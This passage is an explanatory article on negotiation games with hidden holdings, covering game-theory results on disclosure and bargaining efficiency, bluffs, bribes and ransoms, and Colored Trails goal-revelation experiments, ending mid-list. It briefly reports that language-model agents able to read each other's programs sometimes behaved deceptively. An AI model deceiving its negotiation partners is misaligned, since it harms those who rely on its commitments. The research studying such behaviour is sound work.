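# Negotiation games with hidden holdings as tests of cooperation between AI agents

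## How a negotiation game with hidden holdings works

A negotiation game with hidden holdings is a card, chip or board game in which players trade goods or money while each sees only part of what the others have or want. Computer scientists have used such games since at least 2004 to study how people and programs bargain with each other. In recent studies, some of the players are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

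In an invented round, Ana, Ben and Chloe play with red, blue and green cards. A set of three cards of one colour scores 12 points, and any card outside a set scores 1. Each player also starts with ten coins, worth a point each. The dealer gives Ana two reds and a green, Ben two blues and a red, and Chloe two greens and a blue. Each player sees only its own hand.

A player's *holdings* are its cards and coins, and its *need* is what it must obtain to reach its goal. Ana needs a third red card, which would raise her hand from 3 points to 13, so the card is worth 10 points to her. In Ben's hand it scores 1 point. These are *private values* because each player knows only their own figure. Any price between 1 and 10 coins leaves both players better off. At 4 coins, Ana gains 6 points and Ben gains 3. The sum of these gains, 9 points, is the *surplus* of the trade. Haggling over the price shifts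 points between the two players without changing the surplus.

Ben needs Chloe's blue, and Chloe needs Ana's green. All three trades together would create a surplus of 27. If the players make only one of them, they realise a third of the possible surplus, and that share is the *efficiency* of the round.

Players cannot see each other's cards or what a card is worth to someone else. Ana does not know who has the red card, and Ben does not know that his spare card is worth 10 to anyone. If Ana asks for it aloud, she will probably find it, but she will probably have to give up more to get it. Games like this let researchers measure when keeping quiet helps Ana, when it prevents her from getting the card, and how her choice affects Ben and Chloe.

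### Unknown payoffs and unseen cards

Game theorists distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. A player has *imperfect information* when it has not seen some earlier move, including a chance move such as the deal of the cards. It has *incomplete information* when it does not know the game itself, especially what the other players stand to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) makes the same distinction. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, warned in a footnote against confusing the two, then showed how to convert a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information.

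Harsanyi faced an infinite regress. Suppose Ben does not know what a red card is worth to Ana. His price depends on his guess about her value, her offer depends on what she thinks he guesses, his reply depends on what he thinks she thinks, and so on without end. Harsanyi solved this by imagining a lottery before the game starts. Chance draws a "type" for each player, which fixes its payoffs, its resources and what it knows about the others. All players know the probabilities of the lottery, but each sees only its own draw. Every player therefore knows the rules and lacks only the results of the other draws, which turns incomplete information into imperfect information. Each player can then weigh the others' possible types by their probability and choose the action with the highest average payoff.

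In a card game, the deal is a real lottery. Ana's hand determines what a red card is worth to her, so Ben, who has not seen her hand, does not know her payoffs either. Most of these games therefore combine both kinds of ignorance. A designer can also deal out the values directly. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave each of three players ten chips of every colour, all in view. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player privately drew a value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If one player values blue at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90, the first gains $0.30 by trading a blue chip for the second's green one, and the second gains $0.40.

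In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the theory does. *Available games*, the catalogue of the OpenSpiel software library for research on games, lists a bargaining game with hidden valuations only as a game of imperfect information, but lists a sealed-bid auction as a game of both imperfect and incomplete information.

Harsanyi's device depends on everyone knowing the same probabilities. An experimenter can announce them, as Qian and colleagues did, but nobody does this for the two competing firms in Harsanyi's own example, which are each unsure of the other's costs.

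### What the designer decides

A designer has to decide which facts to hide from players, whether a player can prove a hidden fact, whether players can talk, whether deals are binding, how many players take part and how they score. Each decision changes what the game can test.

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2004), in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*, introduced Colored Trails, a game in which players cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the square's colour for each step. A player short of a colour must get it from someone else. In most of their games, players could see the whole board but not each other's chips, so they could work out what the others needed without knowing who had it. They reasoned that if every chip were visible, helping another player would become just a laborious calculation of score changes. They also thought it unrealistic for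 members of a group to know all of each other's capabilities. The game of Qian and colleagues reverses this, with open holdings and hidden values, so a finding from one game need not hold in the other.

Players can also learn hidden facts during play. *Valet* (Goadrich, Morenville and Piette, 2026), a collection of 21 traditional card games for testing programs, lists the ways card games conceal and reveal information. Some are physical, such as a face-up card moving into a private hand. Another is deduction, as when a player fails to follow suit and so must have run out of that suit. In the invented round, if Ana offers 5 coins for a red card, Ben can be fairly sure that she already has two.

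The rules also determine whether Ana can *prove* what she holds. If she can turn her two reds face up, she can make a verifiable disclosure. If she can only say that she has them, her statement is cheap talk, meaning that she gives up nothing to make it and it may be false. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a 1985 card game in which players collect sets of animals. The animals are public, but players keep their money hidden and make offers in face-down money cards, some of them worth zero. The other player must accept or make a counter-offer before seeing the amount. The rules force a player to reveal its wealth to the table only when it bids more than it has in an auction. The chip game of Qian and colleagues has no such rule, and a player cannot prove what a blue chip is worth to it.

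Players may be allowed to talk freely, with restrictions, or not at all. In *Colored Trails*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2005) describe a fixed menu of messages that lets a player propose an exchange, commit to one, retract a commitment, or ask for or suggest a path. A fixed menu makes messages easy to count and limits a dishonest player mostly to breaking its promises. In Cattle Trade, players deceive through the cards they put down.

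Players can break their word only if deals are not binding. In the Colored Trails games of Grosz and colleagues, agreeing to an exchange did not transfer the chips, so a player could agree and then keep them. The students who played did exchange chips, although game theory predicts that none will change hands if the game has a known end and players care only about their own scores. In the last exchange, no player gains by sending the promised chips. Players therefore have no future cooperation to protect in the exchange before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. The prediction is the same whether or not players can see each other's chips.

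*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a player who commits to an action can never withdraw. Each deal narrows the deals that can follow, so the game shows skills that a single bargain cannot, such as choosing whom to approach first. But because players cannot withdraw, the game cannot test whether they keep their promises.

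In a two-player game, each player has only one possible partner, so refusing to trade with that partner means no deal. A third player brings competition and also learns from the bargains the other two make. More players do not guarantee more competition, though. On one board that Grosz and colleagues used, three of the four players each lacked a chip that only the fourth could supply.

Last comes the score. In most published board games the player with the most points wins. Mako Yass, in *Peacewagers so far* (2023), blames that rule for making every such game zero-sum and all but forbidding negotiation. For two players this is right. For three it is too strong, since Ana and Ben can both improve their chances at Chloe's expense, but each of them still has to ask whether the deal helps the other more. The alternative is an own-score game, in which each player tries to raise its own total and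 is indifferent to the rest. Screwtape, in *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive* (2023), named this genre "cohabitive". Grosz and colleagues built an adjustable version:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{base}_i + w \cdot \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{base}_j$$

Here $\text{base}_i$ is what player $i$ earned by its own performance, $N$ is the number of players, and $w$ sets how much the other players' average result counts. At $w = 0$, only a player's own result counts. The experiments also used $w = 0.1$ and $w = 0.9$.

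The goal players are given can differ from the measure used to rank them. Müller and Müller told their language models to maximise expected score, but rated all players by who finished ahead of whom. One model had a higher median score than a hand-written program (3,930 against 3,550) but a lower rating.

### Trade, bluff, bribe and ransom

The same table can produce both plain trades and bluffs. In a plain trade, Ben gives Ana the red card for 4 coins. A bluff is an offer or claim meant to misrepresent a player's position. For example, Ana says she is collecting green and offers Ben 2 coins for the red card.

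Suppose an extra rule lets Chloe inspect Ben's hand and fine him for a false statement about it. If Ben pays her 3 coins not to look, the payment is a bribe because it buys her decision. Gal et al. (2014), who studied corruption with a laboratory game, define corruption as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. Chloe's power to inspect Ben's hand and fine him is what distinguishes her from an ordinary seller.

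A ransom is a payment for something worth more to the payer than to the player who holds it. Chloe notices Ana's interest, buys the red card from Ben for 2 coins although it scores only 1 in her own hand, and demands 9 from Ana. If Ana pays, the surplus is still 9 points, but Chloe gets 7 and the other two get 1 each. If Ana refuses, all 9 are lost, and Chloe is a point worse off than before she bought the card. The difference between ransom and hard bargaining is not always clear, since Ben could have asked for 9 himself, but Chloe acquired the card only because someone else needed it.

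### Why researchers use games, and what games leave out

In a real negotiation an observer rarely knows what a deal was worth to either side. In a game the experimenter sets the payoffs, and so can often calculate the best result the group could have reached. Qian and colleagues did it with a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest total under fixed limits:

$$\max_{a} \sum_i \sum_g v_{ig}\, a_{ig}$$

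where $a_{ig}$ is the number of chips of colour $g$ that player $i$ ends up with and $v_{ig}$ is what one such chip is worth to that player. The limits are that chips neither appear nor vanish, that nobody holds a negative number of them, and that nobody ends worse off than at the start. Dividing the gain that the players achieved by the gain in this solution gives their efficiency.

The benchmark is strict because the program knows every private value and the players do not. Qian and colleagues point out that no procedure for bargaining with private information can guarantee both full efficiency and that players have no reason to misrepresent their values. An efficiency of 80% therefore does not mean that the players lost the other 20% through mistakes. In larger games, the benchmark itself can be impossible to compute. Benac and colleagues could compute exact play only for small instances,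 and measured results in large ones by how much they improved on no negotiation.

Games also let different players start from the same position. Qian and colleagues recorded the starting positions of 216 people and gave the identical positions to a hand-written program and two language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. With three chip colours, people reached 59% of the possible surplus and GPT-4o reached 62%. Although these totals are similar, the complete record of offers shows that they bargained differently. People proposed fairer-looking trades that others often refused, while GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left much of the gain to its partners, who usually accepted.

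It is harder to list what a game leaves out. Gal and colleagues defend Colored Trails on the grounds that it resembles real work, since chips stand for skills and a path across the board stands for a complex task. They expect results to transfer. The resemblance makes that plausible, but someone would still have to measure it. Some distortions come from how a game ends. Real investors mostly want more money, whatever their rank, but in a play-money stock market that Screwtape once ran, only first place counted. Late in the evening, players who were behind began making wild trades that would probably lose them money.

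The choice of game may affect the results as much as the choice of player. Goadrich and colleagues observe that research on hidden-information card games has focused on a few families, such as poker and bridge, so nobody knows how far the results depend on those games. Benac and colleagues advise comparing performances only within one fixed set-up, because changing the protocol or what players can see changes the behaviour under test.

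### Who plays

These experiments use four kinds of player. People, usually students or paid volunteers, are the oldest comparison. Code agents follow fixed, hand-written rules, which can be crude or elaborate. For example, Qian and colleagues' program keeps a list of the values its opponents might have, removes those that an acceptance or refusal contradicts, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. However, a code agent is a poor guide to how its author would behave. In preliminary results from Grosz and colleagues, agents written by students played closer to the no-exchange prediction than people did, and earned less as a result.

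Trained agents learn their behaviour from data or practice. Gal and colleagues fitted a model to people's decisions in a fully visible, two-player version of Colored Trails, estimating how much people weighed their own gain, the joint gain and fairness. An agent that used this model to make offers to people scored 2,880 points. An agent that followed standard game theory scored 2,100 because people rejected more of its offers. Each agent played only 21 games, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

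A language-model agent reads the state of the game as text and writes its move. In Cattle Trade, it also updates a private scratchpad every turn, and it gets the rules but no advice on strategy. The choice of opponent matters for all four kinds of player. In the study by Qian and colleagues, people bargained only with other people and models only with copies of themselves, so the study didn't test GPT-4o's cautious offers against humans, who might have pushed for more.

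## When hiding what you hold or need pays

A player who hides a fact about itself changes both its chance of a deal and its gain from the deal. If $p$ is the chance that a deal goes through and $g$ is the player's own average gain when it does, hiding pays when

$$p_{\text{hidden}} \times g_{\text{hidden}} > p_{\text{shown}} \times g_{\text{shown}}$$

Suppose Ana has two red cards and would gain 10 points from a third, and each coin is worth a point. If she asks for the card aloud, she gets it 95% of the time but pays 8 coins. If she waits for someone to offer one, she gets it 40% of the time but pays only 3. Asking brings her 0.95 × (10 − 8) = 1.9 points on average and waiting brings 0.4 × (10 − 3) = 2.8, so she should wait. But waiting cuts the group's expected surplus from 8.55 points (95% of the 9 points the trade creates) to 3.6 (40%).

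This test covers a single deal in a game where each player cares only about their own score. If the player with the most points wins, Ana would also have to consider how the deal affects her rivals' scores. In a game with several deals, the others would remember what she showed them.

### Hiding how much a card is worth

Suppose Ben holds a card that is worth nothing to him and $v$ points to Ana, where $v$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Ben names one price, Ana accepts or refuses, and the game ends.

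If Ana hides $v$, she accepts a price of $x$ with probability $1-x$, so Ben expects to earn $x(1-x)$. His best price is $x = 1/2$, which earns him 1/4 on average. Ana buys half the time and gains 1/4 on average when she does, so she expects 1/8. The card is worth 1/2 to Ana on average and nothing to Ben, so the possible surplus is 1/2. Together they get 3/8, an efficiency of 75%. The other 1/8 is lost in the rounds where $v$ is below 1/2 and Ana refuses to buy.

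If Ana shows $v$, Ben charges exactly $v$, or slightly less to make sure she accepts. The card always changes hands, so efficiency rises to 100%, but Ben takes the whole gain. Ana therefore does better by hiding $v$. She then has a 1/2 chance of trading, with an average gain of 1/4 when she does, so her expected gain is 1/8 instead of 0. Hiding $v$ lowers Ben's expected gain by 1/4.

The loss depends on who makes the offer. If Ana could name the price, she would offer Ben next to nothing and he would accept, so the card would change hands every time even though he never learned $v$. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the standard prediction that a player with private information can take most of the surplus by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, though the language models tested in the paper departed from it. Ben's price also works only if Ana believes he will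 not lower it after a refusal, a problem that also arises in games with ransoms.

### Hiding which card you need

Now suppose the round has time for one more swap proposal, and it is Ben's turn to make it. He has three spare cards. Ana needs one of them, and getting it would leave her 60 points better off after counting what she gives up. The other two are useless to her.

If Ana hides her need, Ben picks a card at random and she expects 1/3 × 60 = 20 points. If she names the card, he offers it and she gets 60. By hiding her need, she loses an expected 40 points, and Ben gains nothing.

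But her request also tells Ben that she wants the card badly, and he may ask for more in return. If the swap would leave her with less than the 20 points she gets by hiding her need, hiding is better again. In general, if Ben has $n$ spare cards and there is time for $k$ different proposals, hiding brings Ana a fraction $k/n$ of the card's value on average, and she should ask for the card only if she expects Ben to leave her more than that. With ten spare cards and one proposal, asking is better even if he keeps almost 90% of the gain. With three cards and two proposals, it is better only if he keeps less than a third.

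If Ana speaks anyway, Ben's greed does not reduce the surplus, because the swap still goes through and he takes 45 of the 60 points. But when she expects his greed and keeps quiet, two times out of three they miss a swap that both could have profited from. Ben would therefore gain if he could commit in advance to leaving her 30. He would get 30 points, whereas random guessing on the old terms gives him none of the 60.

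Ben has to know which card Ana needs before he can make her a useful offer, but knowing how badly she needs it only helps him ask for more in return. She would like to tell him which card she needs without revealing how badly, but in most games a request reveals something about both. Experiments with Colored Trails have tested this by letting players reveal their goals before bargaining.

### When silence gives a player away

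So far Ben has learned nothing from Ana's silence. If she could have proved what she holds, her silence is itself evidence.

Suppose Ana's hand is worth 0, 50 or 100 points, each equally likely, and Ben will buy it for whatever he expects it to be worth. She can turn it face up before he makes his offer. If she never did, he would offer the average, 50. But if her hand is worth 100, she shows it and gets 100. Ben therefore infers that a hidden hand is worth 0 or 50, and offers 25 for it. That gives Ana a reason to show a hand worth 50 too. She now hides only a worthless hand, so Ben offers nothing for a hidden one. Economists call this *unravelling*.

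*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller with a box that might contain anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully states that the box holds "at least six", it must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. The seller discloses everything even though he has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, conditions Grossman chose because they give a seller the most to gain by misleading.

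Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of several facts about his product but may not misreport them. The salesman never makes a report that earns him less than the full truth would. Buyers whose beliefs are right on average cannot overpay on average, so he could earn more than the full truth would for some products only by earning less for others. He therefore earns the same as he would by telling the full truth. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, an attitude Milgrom described as "extreme skepticism".

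The argument needs several conditions, and a game can break any of them.

A player can do better by hiding her hand if she has to pay to show it. Suppose Ana must pay 30 points to show hers. With a hand worth 100, she still shows it and keeps 70. With a hand worth 50, she would keep 20 by showing it but get 25 by staying quiet, so she stays quiet, as a player with nothing does.

She must also be able to prove the fact. If she can't, she will claim 100 whatever she holds, and Ben will ignore her claim. Grossman treats a claim without a warranty as if the seller had said nothing.

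Ben can assume the worst of Ana's silence only if he knows that she could have shown her hand. Suppose that the rules lock her cards face down half the time, and only she knows when they do. If she shows hands worth 50 and 100 whenever she can, the hands she doesn't show are worth 37.5 on average, so she gets 37.5 points for a worthless hand by pretending that it is locked. This problem does not arise when both players know that they each hold cards and that either is allowed to show them.

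Ben must also infer that silence suggests a weak hand. If he pays every silent player 50, players with weak hands will stay silent and he will overpay for their hands. Grossman assumes that buyers reason correctly about sellers' motives, but experiments are needed to test whether people or programs do.

Some rules limit how much a player can show. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports his $k$ best facts, and the buyer assumes that no unreported fact is better than the worst one reported. Similarly, a player allowed to turn up two cards out of seven should show its best two, and the other players should be sceptical about the remaining five.

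### Why needs unravel in the opposite direction

With holdings, the strong show first. With needs the order reverses, because a seller charges a needy buyer more.

When players can prove how much they need something, staying silent suggests that they need it badly. Suppose a red card is worth 20, 60 or 100 points to Ana, each equally likely, and Ben always offers to sell it for half of what he thinks it is worth to her. If she proves nothing, he estimates its value to her at 60 and asks for 30. Ana would refuse if her value were 20, so in that case she gains by proving it and paying 10. Ben then assumes that if she stays silent, her value is 60 or 100, and he asks for 40. If her value is 60, she now does better by proving it and paying 30. She therefore stays silent only if her value is 100, and she pays 50 instead of the 30 she would have paid if proof were impossible.

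In a card game this chain often breaks down, because a low need is harder to prove than a high one. Ana can prove that she needs red by turning up two red cards, but she may have to show her whole hand to prove that she doesn't. As a result, proving their position is hardest for the players who have the most to gain from it.

Being able to prove a need can also leave Ana worse off. In the game where $v$ lies between 0 and 1 and Ben names one price, suppose Ben takes silence to mean $v = 1$ and charges Ana the full point if she stays silent. She can then do no better than to show her exact value, and he charges exactly that, so she gets nothing instead of the 1/8 she could expect when no proof was possible. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases, where the uninformed party would take the whole gain if it knew everything. It finds that being able to disclose evidence can leave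 a player worse off, but that in other equilibria she can do about as well as under a scheme in which she decides in advance what the other side will learn.

Ana and Ben can both do better when she gives partial evidence about $v$ than when she hides it completely. Suppose she proves only that $v$ lies between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, or between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. Ben's best price is the bottom of the band she shows, because any higher price loses him more in refused sales than it earns on the rest. Every sale then goes through, and Ana expects to gain 1/6 and Ben 1/3. Ana has no reason to prove her exact value, since that would only raise the price. She also has no reason to show less than the band, provided that Ben treats a player who shows nothing as the neediest possible.

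### When both sides have secrets

In the price example, only Ana had a secret. In most games Ben has one too, because the card may be worth something in his own hand. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that, in general, no rules can ensure that two such players trade whenever both would gain.

Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one item. Each player privately values the item at some figure, and neither figure carries information about the other. Every value within each player's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both players care only about the item's value plus or minus the money that changes hands. The rules must then meet three requirements:

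- Each player does best by reporting its value truthfully (*incentive compatibility*).
- No player expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value (*individual rationality*).
- No outsider adds money.

No rules that meet all three make the item change hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller.

An analysis that requires truthful reports still covers ordinary haggling. A referee could ask each player for its value and then haggle on its behalf as a player with that value would. Lying to the referee would then be the same as haggling as if one had a different value, so a player who was already haggling as well as it could would gain nothing by lying. Therefore, if haggling could achieve full efficiency, truthful reports could too.

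One scheme gets both players to report their values truthfully, but it loses money on every trade. If the buyer's reported value $b$ is above the seller's reported value $s$, the buyer pays $s$ and the seller receives $b$. Neither player's report affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. But each trade pays out $b - s$ more than it takes in, and somebody has to cover the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme that makes all of these trades can avoid such a shortfall.

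When both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the possible surplus averages 1/6. The best rules available without a subsidy let the players trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average surplus is then

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two values and $1-d$ is how likely each positive gap is. Efficiency is about 84%. The players miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the surplus, because the trades they miss are the small ones.

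Simple bargaining can reach this limit. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a game in which both players submit sealed offers, which determine whether they trade and at what price. Suppose they trade at the midpoint of the two offers whenever the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. With the same uniform values, one equilibrium has the buyer bid $\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}$ and the seller ask $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}$. A buyer who values the card at 0.7 then bids 0.55, and a seller who values it at 0.5 asks for about 0.58. They fail to trade, although a price of 0.6 would have suited both. The buyer bids below its value and the seller asks above its value because this gets each a better price when they do trade, so neither is making a mistake.

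Qian and colleagues warned against treating full efficiency as a fair target in their chip game because of the theorem. The theorem does not cover every game with secrets on both sides, though. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite it, but in their scenarios the two players' ranges never overlap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lowest acceptable price is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's highest is between $2.10 and $3.00. A fixed price of $2.10 is always acceptable to both players, so any failure to trade there is avoidable.

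Card games also break the assumption that one player's value carries no information about the other's. If Ana holds two of the red cards, fewer are left for everyone else, so her hand is evidence about theirs. Players also usually bargain over several cards at once. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, consider only two assets and still need three numbers to describe what each player privately knows.

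Other changes to the setting can reduce or remove the loss. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, find that some trading rules become more efficient as the number of traders grows. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) finds that joint owners of an asset can pass it to whichever of them values it most, provided that none starts with too large a share. An owner with a middling share does not know whether it will end up buying or selling, so it has less reason to exaggerate in either direction. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a player's payoff is simply the item's value plus money, and find that efficient trade is possible if players' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

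Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that players can report their values but not prove them. If Ana and Ben can prove theirs, nobody has to pay them to be honest. But as in the swap example, a player who proves its need still has no protection against the other player using that information.

### Showing on condition

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose a remedy in which a player commits to reveal its private information only if the other player has committed to reveal its own, or to act fairly on what it learns. Ana would name her card only if Ben had already committed to leave her, say, 30 points.

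In their main example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a territory, and they go to war if Country 2 refuses. To use invented numbers, suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Country 1 thinks the two are equally likely. It can offer 0.2, which only a weak opponent would accept, or 0.6, which either would accept. The low offer gives Country 1 0.8 if its opponent is weak and 0.2, through war, if its opponent is strong, for an average of 0.5. The high offer leaves it only 0.4, so Country 1 makes the low offer and risks war.

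A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength, but inspectors who assessed its army would also discover its weak point, which Country 1 could then attack in secret. If the attack takes another 0.15 from Country 2, proving its strength leaves it with 0.45, less than the 0.6 it can expect from fighting. So it keeps the inspectors out, and the resulting war destroys 0.2 of value.

Unravelling does not help here because Country 2 cannot prove its strength without exposing its weak point. Its rival also has no obvious worst case to infer from silence about the weak point, since Country 2 would want it to look south if the weak point is in the north, and north if it is in the south. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that full unravelling is guaranteed when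 no such circle exists. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that if Country 2 could prove its strength alone, unravelling would work and it would not need to set conditions on what it reveals. In a card game, letting players turn up single cards can therefore bring about much of the disclosure that would otherwise need conditions.

With conditional disclosure, Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 and Country 1 keeps 0.3, each 0.1 more than it would expect from the war.

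In the general version, each player submits a *device*, a rule that determines what the player reveals and does based on the others' devices. If all the devices match, the players show each other everything and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the rest share their information only with each other and punish that player. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure under the harshest punishment. That includes efficient trades that are impossible under Myerson and Satterthwaite's conditions, since a player that must prove how much it values the item cannot lie about it.

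Players need to withhold information from a player who deviates. If everyone disclosed first and punished later, the deviator could use what it had learned to soften the punishment.

Committing to share private information can bring large gains even when neither side has a weak point to protect. The 2022 version describes an auction in which two firms pay their bids but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Each firm privately values the prize at some figure between 0 and 1, and either may prove its value before bidding. In one equilibrium neither does, and the two bids together use up, on average, half of what the prize is worth to the winner. If the firms could commit to compare values first and let the one with the higher value win with a tiny bid, each firm's expected profit would almost double.

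Two players who both reveal only if the other does could wait for each other forever. Matching devices avoid the problem but are brittle, because a device will then refuse to cooperate with a slightly different one that would have behaved identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a computer program that runs the other player's program to predict what it will do. With a small probability $\epsilon$ the program reveals and cooperates without checking, which stops the two programs from simulating each other endlessly. A shared random signal makes all copies do this at the same moment. A cheat can exploit the unchecked cases, but only a little. Its extra gain is at most

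$$\bar{u}\left((1-\epsilon)^{-2} - 1\right)$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the largest payoff in the game. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ that is about 2% of $\bar{u}$.

The scheme requires players to prove private facts, make binding commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and show that the program they have disclosed is the one that controls their behaviour. Reading a program may also expose secrets its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or placing copies of the agents in a sealed environment where they can inspect each other and send out only their decisions. If a copy tries to pass on something that another agent's device withheld, the environment deletes its contents. The researchers acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and commitment, and that separately trained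 neural networks might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the same objections about impracticality and incompatible implementations. Being able to read another agent's program also does not guarantee cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents with that ability behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

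Cryptography may supply part of what is missing. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how someone can commit to hidden rules and attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the rules have a stated property and reveals nothing else about them. Ben could prove that his pricing rule always leaves Ana at least 30 points without showing her the rule or opening his program. Ana would still need assurance that her information went only to the rule and not to Ben.

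The players still have to agree on how to divide the gain. In the swap example, any promise that leaves Ana with between 20 and 60 points is at least as good for both players as silence. If she insists on 50 and Ben will commit to no more than 30, she stays silent and they are back to a one-in-three guess.

A binding offer can provide some of the same protection in an ordinary card game. Suppose the rules let Ben offer "any one of my three spare cards for your green card". He commits to these terms before he learns which card Ana needs, and she names the card only if she accepts. He still has to guess how much she wants it, so he will sometimes ask for too much and lose the deal.

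## Colored Trails: showing or hiding a goal before bargaining

Players in Colored Trails give up a chip of the matching colour for every square they enter, so the chips a player needs depend on its goal square. In the main experiments on revealing goals, players could see the board and each other's chips, but only their own goals. A player who revealed its goal therefore let the other player trace a path to it and work out which chips the first player was missing and how many.

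### One exchange

*A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011) describes an exchange between two players, Bob and Alice, who have 24 chips each. Bob is three squares from his goal and lacks one purple chip. Alice is five squares from hers and lacks two green ones. Reaching the goal scores 100 points, and each leftover chip scores 5. A player who doesn't reach the goal loses 10 points for each square left. Without a deal neither can move, so Bob scores 24 × 5 − 3 × 10 = 90 and Alice scores 24 × 5 − 5 × 10 = 70.

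Bob offers two green chips for two purple ones. Both players would then reach their goals, Bob with 21 chips left and Alice with 19, for scores of 205 and 195. Bob would gain 115 points and Alice 125, a surplus of 240.

But Bob has revealed his goal, so Alice knows that he needs only one purple chip. She rejects his offer and proposes one purple chip for four green ones. If he accepts, he gains 100 points and she gains 140. The surplus is still 240, but Bob gets 15 points less than under his own offer. He loses 5 of those points because Alice knows that one purple chip is enough, and the other 10 because she asks for two more green chips.

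### Revealing a goal on request

For *The Effects of Goal Revelation on Computer-Mediated Negotiation*, Gal, D'souza and colleagues (2009) recruited 22 students and other adults in the Boston area and paid them according to their scores. The participants played in pairs on a five-by-five board, with seven chips each and four minutes to take turns making offers. Ten could only accept or refuse an offer. The other twelve could also respond by asking for the proposer's goal. The proposer then either revealed it or refused by making a new offer. Dsouza, Gal and colleagues (2013) describe the same experiment in *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation* and state that players could not misreport their goals.

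The researchers compared 65 games that both groups played from the same starting positions. The gains in the table are average points above what a player would have scored without a deal.

| | Asking allowed | Asking not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in a deal | 47 | 38 |
| Joint gain, all 65 games | 72 | 62 |
| Joint gain, the 30 games in which someone revealed a goal | 49 | 32 |
| Gain of the player who revealed | 41 | 23 |
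| Gain of the player who asked | 8 | 9 |

The right-hand column of the last three rows shows how players in the same positions did when nobody could ask about goals. Players who revealed a goal gained 18 points more than their counterparts in that column, and players who asked did about as well as theirs. Gal and colleagues suggest that an asker who saw the goal could offer chips the other player needed in return for chips that player did not need. Without that information, players had to find such a swap by guessing.

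In 51 of the 65 games, one player could reach its goal alone and the other could not. The dependent players made most of the revelations, and the independent players did most of the asking. In games with a revelation, dependent players gained an average of 56 points compared with making no deal, while independent players lost 9. In games without one, dependent players gained 35 and independent players lost 15. So the askers did not use what they learned to demand more from players who needed help, and those who revealed their goals benefited partly because their partners were kind.

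It is unclear whether dependent players scored higher overall when asking was allowed. The paper gives them 40 points with asking and 50 without, but 40 cannot be the average of the 56 and 49 points it reports for games with and without revelations.

The group that could ask played 112 games, and players revealed at least one goal in 49 of them. Players agreed to 76% of requests, so goals stayed hidden mostly because nobody asked. People asked more often on boards with few good exchanges. Dsouza and colleagues also built a model to decide when to ask. In simulations, it reduced the asker's expected loss from 6.4 points to 5.0, so even well-timed questions left the asker worse off on average, to the other player's benefit.

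The statistical evidence is weak. Sixteen of the starting positions led to a deal only when players could ask, and seven only when they could not. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 9% of the time. For the joint gain over all games, the paper's test statistic implies a probability of about 11%, but the paper reports 4%. The same 22 people played all of these games, so the results are not independent.

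### The revelation game

Peled, Gal and Kraus moved the decision to the start of the game, before either player had made an offer. They called the result a revelation game. It has two phases, revelation and bargaining, and runs as follows:

1. Each player sees two possible goals for itself and two for the other player. It knows which of its own is real, and gives each of the other's a 50% chance.
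2. Both players decide at the same time whether to reveal their real goal. Neither sees the other's decision until both have made one, and neither can show a false goal.
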